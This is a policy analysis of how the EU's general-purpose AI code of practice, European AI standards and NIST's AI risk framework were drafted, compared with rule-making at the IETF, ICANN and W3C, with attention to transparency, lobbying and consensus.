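| Funding for weaker parties | Money for staff time and technical advice | Only companies can afford to read everything |
| Date for review | A month by which somebody must reconsider the text | The rule stays in force after its evidence has gone out of date |

Suppose the regulator in the hospital example drafts its rule on identity checks, and a nurses' union comments that attacks at night are the most dangerous because few staff are on duty to switch to paper records. The next draft does not mention night attacks. If the drafters reply that staffing is a matter for the hospital inspectorate, the union can dispute that reason or go to the inspectorate. Without a reply, the union can't tell whether the drafters disagreed with the comment, misunderstood it or never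 read it.

Written answers are the most demanding of the six, since they force the drafters to have a reason. They also take time.

### How the EU drafted its AI code

The EU AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers introduced the concept of general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and left the duties vague. Technical standards, the usual way to fill in such details, were too slow for the timetable, so lawmakers provided for a *code of practice*, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law.

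The European Commission's AI Office ran the process. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with assessing severe risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside companies.

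The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, to write the text, while participants only commented on it. According to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests". Bengio chaired the group on technical measures.

The chairs received 427 submissions before they began drafting. They published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, they met the working groups, held workshops for providers and collected written comments. The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second 336. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, but the code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

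The process did well by the standard of published drafts, since anyone could compare three versions. The chairs also published a website with summaries and answers to common questions. This was an attempt to translate between experts and users, which *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later article by Cash's group, lists as one thing that effective systems do.

But the comparison ended in March, because the chairs published no further draft before the final text four months later. CAIDP, which took part in the process, reports in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* that closing workshops took place on 2 and 3 July and that the organisers had not circulated the copyright text beforehand. Participants therefore had the least to read when the chairs were settling the hardest questions.

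The chairs did worse on written answers. They described their main changes in each draft but did not respond to submissions one by one. They could hardly have done so in the three weeks between the first comment deadline and the second draft. If each of the 354 submissions had taken an hour to answer, every chair and vice-chair would have spent about 27 hours on replies. Replying to groups of similar comments would have taken much less time and was probably feasible for the third draft, which took almost three months.

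### How discrimination left the main list

The treatment of discrimination shows what the published drafts reveal and what they leave out. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", and the chairs had to decide which risks those were. A model used to screen job applicants, for example, might mark down people who write in a particular dialect. If thousands of employers build on that model, the same bias affects applicants to all of them.

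| Version | Date | Place of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | One of six named systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Still on the main list |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On a list of optional risks |
| Final code | July 2025 | Not among the four named risks, but providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |

The law firm DLA Piper lists the six risks in the first draft: discrimination, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation, and the use of AI to automate AI research. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a list that providers could choose whether to assess.

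The move mattered because providers had to define levels of risk, and say which level would be unacceptable, for every risk on the main list but not for optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that outside assessors also had to check only the risks that the provider had selected. They therefore had no duty to ask about discrimination if the provider left it out.

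The chairs' stated reason was that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, would address these risks better. CDT, a digital rights group, examined each law. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished products, and a product built on a powerful model may fall outside them. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law on dominant technology firms requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

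The chairs also argued from the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Biased screening existed long before such models, so on this reading it is not a systemic risk. The critics relied on the rest of the definition, which mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and on an explanatory passage in the Act that mentions "harmful bias and discrimination". CDT also cited research suggesting that larger models can become more prejudiced against African American English even as they understand it better, which would mean that the risk grows with capability.

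Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act, from the centre-right to the Greens, sided with the critics. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible Commission vice-president, they argued that the chairs had confused which providers have extra duties with what those duties cover. A model's capabilities help to decide whether its provider has extra duties, they argued, but any provider that has them must assess every systemic risk, including those to democracy and fundamental rights. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and asked the vice-president to reject any code that kept it.

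The negotiators' view of what they intended deserves weight, but the wording they agreed on supports the chairs more than they acknowledge in their letter. The definition does contain the phrase about capabilities, but the explanatory passage makes it difficult to believe that lawmakers meant to leave discrimination out. A process for filling in details was also a poor place to settle a dispute about the scope of the law. The AI Office could have asked the Commission's lawyers for a published opinion before the third draft, and everyone could then have argued over the same text.

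It is less clear who persuaded the chairs. Fortune (2025) reports that American AI companies had increased their lobbying and that the lawmakers suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration. Civil society groups objected to the same change in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), and to the downgrading of risks involving child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The drafts don't name anyone who asked for the change. Readers can date it to within three months and read the official reason, but they cannot check whether that reason came before the lobbying.

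The final code partly addressed the critics' objections. Providers must now consider fundamental rights when they look for risks beyond the four the code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation). But each provider decides whether a risk it finds is systemic. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the eight, thought negotiators had secured provisions on rights and copyright but that providers had also won concessions. WITNESS, a human rights group that had objected to the third draft, still thought the drafters had put the private sector's interests ahead of stronger rights protections.

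### Who had access to the drafters

Providers could attend working groups like everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that other participants often had little influence beyond upvoting questions on Slido, an audience polling tool. According to the European Commission's fuller account, participants could also speak and put questions to the chairs.

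Both accounts can be true. If 1,000 people split evenly among four groups, each group had 250 people, and giving each of them two minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide make models powerful enough for the safety rules to apply, which is few enough that each could have a proper conversation.

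The European Commission defended the workshops on the ground that the code's main addressees were the providers, who would have to follow it. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the organisers shared high-level minutes with the other participants. According to the Commission, the chairs also announced in March that they would invite civil society, and businesses that build on the models, to workshops.

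Companies had good reason to speak separately. An engineer may admit in private that a test is unreliable but will not do so in front of competitors and campaigners. That justifies discussing technical weaknesses confidentially, but it is a much weaker reason to hide which changes a company wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". This was an argument about policy, which other participants could have answered if they had seen it.

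Complaints about access grew towards the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access at the final stage. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two campaign groups took a separate complaint about conflicts of interest in the drafting to the European Ombudswoman that June. The Ombudswoman investigates complaints against EU institutions, and the groups said the Commission had failed to respond to them.

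Google complained that other participants outweighed the developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to "overly prescriptive" rules and described the working groups as led by civil society. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, Kroet reports.

The changes to the text are better evidence of whether the balance was right than complaints from both sides, because each side gains from complaining whatever happens. Between the second and third drafts, the changes all favoured providers. The chairs moved rights risks to the optional list and dropped numerical performance indicators. CDT notes that they also stopped encouraging companies to publish their safety documents by default and asked for publication only where it was needed to assess or reduce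 risk.

CDT thought the third draft strengthened the requirement for outside assessment of models, but WITNESS read it as a retreat from outside evaluation. Both are specialist groups that had studied the change, and a marked-up text with a sentence of explanation should have prevented their disagreement.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that some participants praised the process as inclusive and thought the obstacles were the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge needed to follow it. Funding could have reduced both, for example by paying for a patients' group to hire an engineer for six months. The Commission's account of the process mentions no such support. Meetings were online, which saved travel costs but did little to help organisations that had nobody to send.

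When the AI Office later thanked participants, it cited more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses, according to CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These totals measure only the size of the process. MSI Integrity found that voluntary initiatives also often presented their scale as proof of their effect.

### Who signed, and how the code can change

The process was clearer about who made decisions than about who influenced them. The chairs wrote the text, and the Commission and the AI Board, where EU governments sit, judged it adequate. Companies could then sign it or show in another way that they complied with the Act.

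Twenty-six companies were among the code's first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Euronews, 2025). Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed. There were still none on a later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and xAI as a partial signatory.

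An earlier version of that list from the European Commission had 28 names. Eight of them no longer appear, and one name is new. The eight were little-known organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the change barely affects how much of frontier AI the code covers. Meta's absence matters more, but the law still applies to Meta.

The rule for revising the code is its weakest feature. The third draft's preamble provides for "regular review" but sets no interval. It lets the AI Office encourage updates when the technology, standards or risks change, but signatories have to sign again for each update. If a serious incident showed that the safety chapter needed a new test, the AI Office could organise the drafting, but a company that disliked the result could decline to sign. The Commission might then declare the old version inadequate, which would push the company to sign or prove its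 compliance some other way. This pressure could work, but it is slower than changing a rule.

Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce is transparent in one respect, because the Commission publishes its members and rules of procedure. But much of a code's meaning becomes clear when somebody has to apply it to a difficult case, and the nurses, copyright holders and academics who commented on the drafts are not signatories. In effect, a smaller group now interprets a text that was drafted through an open process.

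The chairs hoped a formal European standard would eventually replace the code, but the experience of the committee that writes Europe's AI standards suggests this could take some time.

### The standards committee that missed its deadline

Besides general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Companies that follow approved European standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Whoever writes the standards therefore has considerable influence over what the law requires.

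Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave this job to a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission formally asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The first of the new drafts, on quality management, reached public comment only at the end of October 2025, six months after the deadline.

Judged by the six practices, JTC 21 has clear rules for making decisions. Experts seek consensus in working groups, and national standards bodies vote on the result, with larger countries' votes counting for more. The public can comment late in the process, when a draft reaches the formal enquiry stage. The EU funds a few European bodies that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment. The Commission's account of the code describes less support than this. But these bodies cannot vote on the standards, and most experts take part because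 an employer pays for their time.

In a separate report in January 2025, the campaigners who criticised the code found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Many of these members come from firms that sell compliance services and would gain from strict standards, so their affiliation does not imply that they all wanted weak ones. But experts who work on standards full time can attend every meeting and read every draft, which a volunteer from a disability charity cannot do, and consensus favours those who take part until the end.

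The delay probably had causes besides company influence. The committee had to turn broad legal duties, including protection of fundamental rights, into requirements that engineers could test, and it had little established practice to copy. Its members also disagreed about how far to rely on existing international standards, which mostly describe how an organisation should manage AI and were not written to protect the people a product affects.

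In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that assigned the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed a standard to be published after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote. This saved months by removing some of the steps at which a minority could object. A body that spends two years building consensus and then drops part of the process under pressure loses some of the benefits of both consensus and speed.

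In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies the late standards as a key factor in the delay, citing the package's own introductory text. Rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, would move from August 2027 to August 2028. A job applicant rejected by biased software may therefore wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

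A standards committee's missed deadline thus postponed a law that Parliament and governments had already passed, which no participant in an open debate could easily have done. MSI Integrity had warned that procedure-heavy processes let opponents of change win by delay, and the delay here had the same effect, whether or not anybody intended it. Lawmakers could have limited that effect by preparing a fallback. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late or neglect fundamental rights, but those also have to be drafted.

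European experts seem to value standardisation with industry but not want the EU to rely on industry self-regulation. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a small panel using a version of the Delphi method. On average, panel members rated the importance of standardisation with industry for keeping EU rules flexible at 3.56. Their average agreement that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity checks and codes of practice was only 1.95.

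### NIST's voluntary framework

Congress asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for something less ambitious, a voluntary framework that organisations could use to manage AI risks. The resulting *AI Risk Management Framework* sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no threshold that a company must meet, and no American law requires companies in general to use it.

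NIST began with a public request for information in July 2021. It published a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and held workshops during the process. More than 240 organisations submitted about 400 sets of formal comments, and NIST posted comments online under the commenters' names. It published the final version on 26 January 2023, about 18 months after the first request. The European code was faster, taking less than ten months from its opening session, but NIST's commenters had longer to read each draft and could read each other's arguments.

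A voluntary text is much easier to finish because a company that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it, and so has less reason to fight over the wording. NIST also kept final control of the text, as the EU code's chairs did, so it did not need to reach consensus. NIST's process looks smoother than JTC 21's partly because less depended on the result, which makes the comparison a little unfair to Europe.

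Updating was also quick at first. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, came into wide use just as NIST was finishing the framework. NIST left the framework as it was and wrote a companion document, the *Generative AI Profile*, with the help of a public working group of about 2,500 people. It released a draft in April 2024 and the final version that July. The profile covers 12 risks, including harmful bias and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. A supplement like this lets a body respond to new technology without renegotiating the parts of a framework that still work.

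The NIST framework promises a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028, whereas the preamble to the EU code's third draft set no date. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The recommendation did not follow from new evidence about AI or from the framework's own review. The organisations that commented in 2022 can contest such deletions effectively only if NIST first publishes the revised text as a draft, as it did with both earlier versions.

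## How well has internet governance made and revised its rules?

The organisations that make the internet's rules have worked in the open for decades. They have often had less control over the text of those rules, or more at stake in it, than NIST had with its AI framework.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let computers exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages domain names such as example.org. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers, and the Internet Governance Forum is a yearly UN conference that makes no decisions.

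| Change | Start | Result | Time | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF treats mass surveillance as an attack | Disclosures, June 2013 | Policy, May 2014 | 11 months | People writing IETF standards |
| TLS 1.3, stronger encryption for the web | Wish list, August 2013 | Standard, August 2018 | 5 years | Nobody |
| End of US oversight of ICANN | Announcement, March 2014 | Contract lapsed, October 2016 | 2½ years | ICANN |
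| Privacy for domain owners | EU law, April 2016 | Policy in force, August 2025 | 9 years 4 months | Companies with ICANN contracts |
| Do Not Track | W3C group, September 2011 | Group closed without a standard, January 2019 | 7 years 4 months | Nobody |

### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF has no members, and its working groups take no binding votes. Anyone can join a group's mailing list, read the drafts and object to them. Participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers. Chairs run each group, and senior volunteers called area directors, who together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), approve the finished texts. The IETF publishes these in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs).

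David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, summed up the IETF's method in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code means that engineers build working versions of a draft and connect them to one another, which exposes errors that readers miss. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explained how rough consensus should work, partly because he thought chairs had begun to count the people on each side.

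Voting would be impractical, because nobody can say who the voters are and a large company could win by signing up its staff. The chair instead looks for unanswered objections. Resnick suggests asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then asking why. The group may accept the objection and change the text, or persuade the objector that the flaw is tolerable. If neither happens, the chair can still declare rough consensus, as long as the group has understood the objection and given a reason for not acting on it.

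Resnick tests the rule with two cases. In the first, a hundred people support a design and five warn that it will clog the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. In the second, an engineer who has lost an argument recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to demand the rejected design. If the chair asks each of them for a reason and none gives one, the chair may side with the few experts who did the work. Under this rule, the nurses' lone comment about night attacks would hold up the hospital regulator's draft until somebody replied to it.

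At meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum so they can gauge opinion without a count. Resnick thinks a hum should start the discussion rather than end it. He also thinks that people who give up arguing out of exhaustion have not consented, and that their technical point still needs an answer.

The method relies heavily on the chair's judgement, though an objector can appeal to an area director, then to the IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee with a wider view of the IETF's work. Resnick's document is only advice, and its approach suits technical questions best. A group can test whether a design clogs the network, but it has no comparable way to answer the objection that the design gives governments too much power.

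### One threat model, half revised

The IETF's nearest equivalent to a risk assessment is its *threat model*, a description of what attackers can do. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) told designers to assume that an attacker has nearly complete control of the connection between two computers and can read, delete or alter any packet of data, or forge new ones. Designers were also to assume that nobody has broken into either computer, because protecting a conversation after a break-in is extraordinarily difficult.

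In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had copied. They showed that American and British agencies were collecting internet traffic in bulk. IETF participants debated the news at a plenary meeting that November and then on mailing lists. In May 2014, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the community's consensus that designers should work against such surveillance wherever possible.

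Little of this concerned new attacker abilities. The 2003 model already included an attacker who could read everything, and Farrell and Tschofenig defined pervasive monitoring by its indiscriminate scale, not by any new technique. In AI risk assessment terms, the hazard was the same but its likelihood had risen. Designers could previously treat such an attacker as a worst case and leave encryption optional, but the attacker had now become an ordinary condition of using the internet.

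They also treated motives as irrelevant. A spy agency, an advertising firm and a criminal can all use the same techniques, so a protocol that stops one has to stop them all. Ignoring motives probably made agreement easier, since nobody had to decide whether any particular government was in the wrong.

The resulting duty required designers only to have a good answer if somebody asked whether monitoring was relevant to their work. They did not have to write a new section in every document. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF does not control whether anybody uses its standards, and that network managers and spam filters have legitimate reasons to look at traffic. They left the conflict between those uses and protection against monitoring to later cases. The IETF could publish the text six months after the plenary largely because it was a few pages of principle.

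Nobody revised the other half of the 2003 model. Some of Snowden's documents described agencies obtaining data from internet companies, which encryption between a user and a company can't prevent. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed amendments because a model concerned only with communications "may not entirely match today's reality". McFadden and Reid (2022) tried again in *Internet Threat Model*, but both drafts expired.

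The reason Rescorla and Korver gave in 2003 still holds, though one could also suspect the influence of participants' employers, many of which run the computers at the other end of the connection. Engineers knew how to encrypt more traffic but not how to write a protocol that protects people from the company they are communicating with. An assessing body tends to update the parts of its assessment that its members know how to act on.

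### How the banks lost, and where they went next

The TLS (Transport Layer Security) protocol encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. According to Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)*, Eric Rescorla presented a wish list for a new version in August 2013, three months before the surveillance plenary. The list included faster connections and the removal of outdated features, so the 2014 policy was at most one of the reasons for TLS 1.3.

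The change that caused the trouble was *forward secrecy*. In one older method, the browser invented a secret and encrypted it with the website's long-term public key. Anyone who recorded the traffic and obtained the matching private key years later could read all of it. TLS 1.3 relies instead on a method named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. The browser picks a random number $a$ and sends $g^a$, and the server picks $b$ and sends $g^b$, where $g$ is a public value and the arithmetic wraps around a very large prime (or uses an equivalent on an elliptic curve). Each side can then compute the same key:

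$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but cannot feasibly work out $a$ or $b$ from them. The two sides discard $a$ and $b$ afterwards, so someone who later steals the server's long-term key learns nothing about old conversations.

Many banks depended on the weakness because they sent copies of their encrypted traffic to monitoring devices that held the private keys. In September 2016 BITS, a group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the IETF to delay TLS 1.3. It argued that its members needed to read traffic to catch fraud and malware and to trace faults, and that the law required them to keep the messages of certain employees, such as brokers. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) said no on the mailing list, as the group eventually did, and added that the old method had been removed from the text about a dozen drafts earlier.

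An open process depends on who takes part, and the banks had joined late. Their objection still took up another 18 months. Their supporters proposed that a server could use the same $b$ for every connection and give a copy to its monitoring devices, which could then compute $(g^a)^b$ for any recorded session. The connection would look normal to browsers. Housley (2017) reported that when the chairs called for a hum in July 2017 on whether to work on the problem, the room was evenly split. He wished they had also asked about a version that both sides would have to switch on.

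That version followed in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (2017). According to the minutes of the March 2018 meeting that considered it (IETF, 2018), participants asked who would receive the keys and whether governments could force operators to share them. Nobody had formally analyzed its security, as had been done for TLS 1.3 itself. One supporter asked for a vote, but the chairs took a hum and found "no consensus to adopt".

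When a group is evenly split, requiring consensus favours the existing draft. Here that draft was the safer one, but the same rule would have protected a weak design if the weakness had been in the original draft and the critics had arrived late.

The IETF published *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) in August 2018 and has since replaced it with a newer text. All the public-key methods for agreeing keys in TLS 1.3 provide forward secrecy, according to SecurityWeek, which cited the IETF's list of changes.

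According to EFF, a digital rights group that campaigned against the banks' design, BITS then took it to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, which published it in October 2018 as "eTLS". The security area directors of the IETF (2018) protested, mainly about the name. They pointed out that an ordinary browser could connect to an eTLS server without modification. ETSI changed the name to ETS and kept the design. Companies that dislike an AI code or standard can look for a friendlier body in the same way, and the first body can do little except object.

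Most of the web adopted the original anyway. IETF's *TLS 1.3* (2019) reports more use of it in the five months after publication than its predecessor had in five years. By August 2019, it secured between 27% and 30% of connections in the main browsers. According to Cloudflare figures reported in heise online's *Cloudflare Report*, 52% of traffic in 2025 had encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Browsers offer that protection only with TLS 1.3, so at least half of the traffic must have used it. No law required this, but a few companies make most browsers and host much of the web. Several of them had helped write the standard, and it made their products faster.

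### Seven out of ten

A dispute about the next change to TLS has tested rough consensus harder. A large enough quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman method, so engineers are adding a replacement called ML-KEM. Most deployments use both, so an attacker must break both. One draft lets companies use ML-KEM alone, which slightly reduces the overhead of each connection but leaves no second defence if ML-KEM has an undiscovered flaw.

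*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) traces the argument through three "last calls", the final requests for objections within the working group. The first ended in December 2025 without consensus. In July 2026 the chairs declared rough consensus and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and recognised experts. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, one chair replied that no threshold defines rough consensus and that they would release no further analysis.

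Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who opposes the draft, had already appealed several times. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no process failures by the area directors but declined to rule directly on the group's decision to adopt the draft. Two of the area directors stood aside from the case. The IAB denied a later appeal, and a message in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* quotes the IAB's clarification that it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited final comments until 13 August.

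The objectors did change the draft. The chairs added a warning about random numbers after one complaint, and a critic who had asked for more formal analysis said that a revision had met his technical objections. Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the outcome can be defended but the counting can't, which seems right. By Resnick's account, support from seven in ten participants doesn't show whether anyone answered the other three. The chairs could have published a list of the main objections with the group's reply to each. Without one, outsiders have to trust the chairs, much as participants in the EU's AI code had to trust theirs.

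### ICANN, where the rules bind

The IETF cannot require anyone to adopt its standards, but ICANN, a non-profit company in California, can enforce its policies through contracts. It has contracts with the firms that run domain endings such as .org (*registries*) and those that sell domain names to the public (*registrars*), which oblige them to follow policies adopted by an agreed procedure.

Policy for domain endings that don't belong to a country starts in a council with two houses, one for registries and registrars and the other for commercial and non-commercial internet users. The council commissions a report on the problem. A working group drafts recommendations, the public comments on them, and the council votes. If a supermajority approves, ICANN's board can reject the policy only by a vote of more than two-thirds. Governments advise the board through their own committee, and the board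 needs 60% of its votes to reject advice they all agree on. Since neither house can pass a policy without support from the other, companies have a large say over rules that will bind them.

Until 2016 the US government held a contract that gave it oversight of the internet's master list of domain endings. Many governments had long disliked this, and the Snowden disclosures made it harder to defend. In March 2014 the US government said it would give up the role if ICANN's community could design a replacement that was not run by governments. The design took two years, and the handover came a year later than first planned. The new arrangement gave representatives of ICANN's constituent groups the power to reject its budget and remove its directors. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it the day before the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. The engineers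 cared most that the network keep working, and it worked as before the next morning.

The proposed sale of the registry for .org, the domain ending that many charities use, was a harder test of the new arrangements. The Internet Society, a non-profit that also helps to fund the IETF, owned the registry and agreed in November 2019 to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. A few months earlier, ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to the sale. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN's board to withhold it. The board refused consent on 30 April 2020, citing the change to a for-profit owner and about $360 million of debt that the registry would have to carry.

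Thousands of comments had failed to save the price limit, but a contract clause and an attorney general with legal authority over ICANN stopped the sale. The protests surely helped bring the attorney general in. Still, the case is weak evidence that a multistakeholder process corrects itself, because the decisive letter came from a government.

ICANN's handling of domain owners' data shows how slow the ordinary procedure can be. For decades anyone could look up the name, address and telephone number of a domain's owner in a public directory called WHOIS. Police, trademark lawyers, security researchers and spammers all relied on it. European privacy regulators began warning ICANN about it in 2003. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, with heavy fines from May 2018, and ICANN's board approved emergency rules eight days before the fines started. The rules let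 companies hide most personal details but could last no more than a year.

A working group finished its recommendations for a permanent policy in February 2019, and the board accepted most of them that May. Turning them into enforceable text took almost five more years, partly because participants could not agree on how fast companies must answer urgent requests from the police. ICANN published the policy in February 2024, and it became binding on 21 August 2025. At that point, ICANN still had no permanent system for deciding who may see the hidden data.

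The wait did little harm to domain owners, since the emergency rules already hid their details. It hurt investigators more, because each company decided in its own way whether to help them. AI regulators could similarly combine a quick temporary rule that expires on a fixed date with a slower process to replace it. ICANN's experience suggests they should also decide in advance what happens if the slower process overruns.

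### Do Not Track

In September 2011 the W3C set up a group to define a signal that a browser could send if its user did not want to be tracked. The technical part was trivial, a short line added to each page request, but the group could not agree on what a company receiving the signal had to stop doing.

Advertising firms were willing to stop choosing advertisements based on people's browsing history, but wanted to keep collecting the data to count views, detect fraud and do research. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. Each side blocked the other's definition. Microsoft worsened the dispute in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default was not a user's choice, and some said they would ignore the signal.

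In July 2013 the chairs refused to use the advertising industry's proposal as the base text. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and prominent privacy advocate, resigned that month because he saw no path to agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main group, withdrew in September. The remaining members worked on the technical details until January 2019, when the W3C closed the group because too few companies had adopted its work.

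W3C standards are voluntary, and no American law required companies to honor the signal. California required websites to disclose how they responded to it, but a company could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. Advertising firms were therefore better off with deadlock than with any likely agreement. Deadlock would not have helped the banks in the TLS dispute, because browser makers could go ahead without them.

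A later signal, Global Privacy Control, does much the same job with similar engineering, but California's privacy rules require companies to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that involved its failure to do so. AI companies asked to agree on a safety threshold would have the same reason to stall if they could carry on without an agreement. A default rule that applied until they agreed would remove that reason.

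### A forum without decisions

The Internet Governance Forum came out of the same Tunis summit that defined internet governance, and first met in Athens in 2006. A committee drawn from governments, companies, technical groups and civil society plans each year's programme. The Forum cannot adopt binding rules or supervise anyone, which made it acceptable both to governments that wanted UN control of the internet and to those that wanted none.

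The UN renewed the Internet Governance Forum for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. When the General Assembly reviewed the Tunis commitments in December 2025, it made the Forum permanent but gave it no new powers. Supporters can point to well over a hundred national and regional forums that copy it, and to officials and engineers who would not otherwise have met. Its effect on any particular rule is nearly impossible to trace. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN Panel reports, has a similar design and produces chairs' summaries instead of negotiated commitments.

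### Who the system serves

Defenders of this system argue that the people who understand a technology should write its rules. As proof, they cite the billions of devices from rival makers, in countries that distrust one another, that exchange data over a single network. The main alternative, negotiation among governments, has looked worse. When governments met in Dubai in 2012 to revise a UN telecommunications treaty, 89 countries signed the new text and 55 did not, largely because of a dispute over whether it would extend to the internet.

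The argument is strong for technical standards, but it depends on an incentive that is mostly absent in AI safety. A computer that doesn't follow the IETF's basic protocols can't communicate with the others, which hurts its maker immediately. An AI company could ignore an agreed limit on dangerous capabilities and still have a working product, perhaps a better one than its rivals have. Do Not Track is therefore a closer precedent for voluntary AI safety rules than TLS is.

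Critics reply that "the people who understand the technology" are mostly employees of large firms. Staff of Cisco, Huawei, Google and Ericsson are among the IETF's most frequent authors. Company influence did not win the dispute for the banks, but the group that prevailed included browser makers and hosting companies as well as academics. The users whose traffic was at stake happened to want the same thing as Mozilla, Rescorla's employer at the time.

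Formal openness also does not guarantee broad participation. Corinne Cath, who studied the IETF at first hand, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that its combative culture and reliance on informal networks keep out many people its rules would admit. Stephen McQuistin and colleagues examined 2.4 million emails and 8,711 RFCs in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), and found that standards had become more complex and slower to produce. Slow work favours people whose employers pay for their time, as it does on Europe's AI standards committee.

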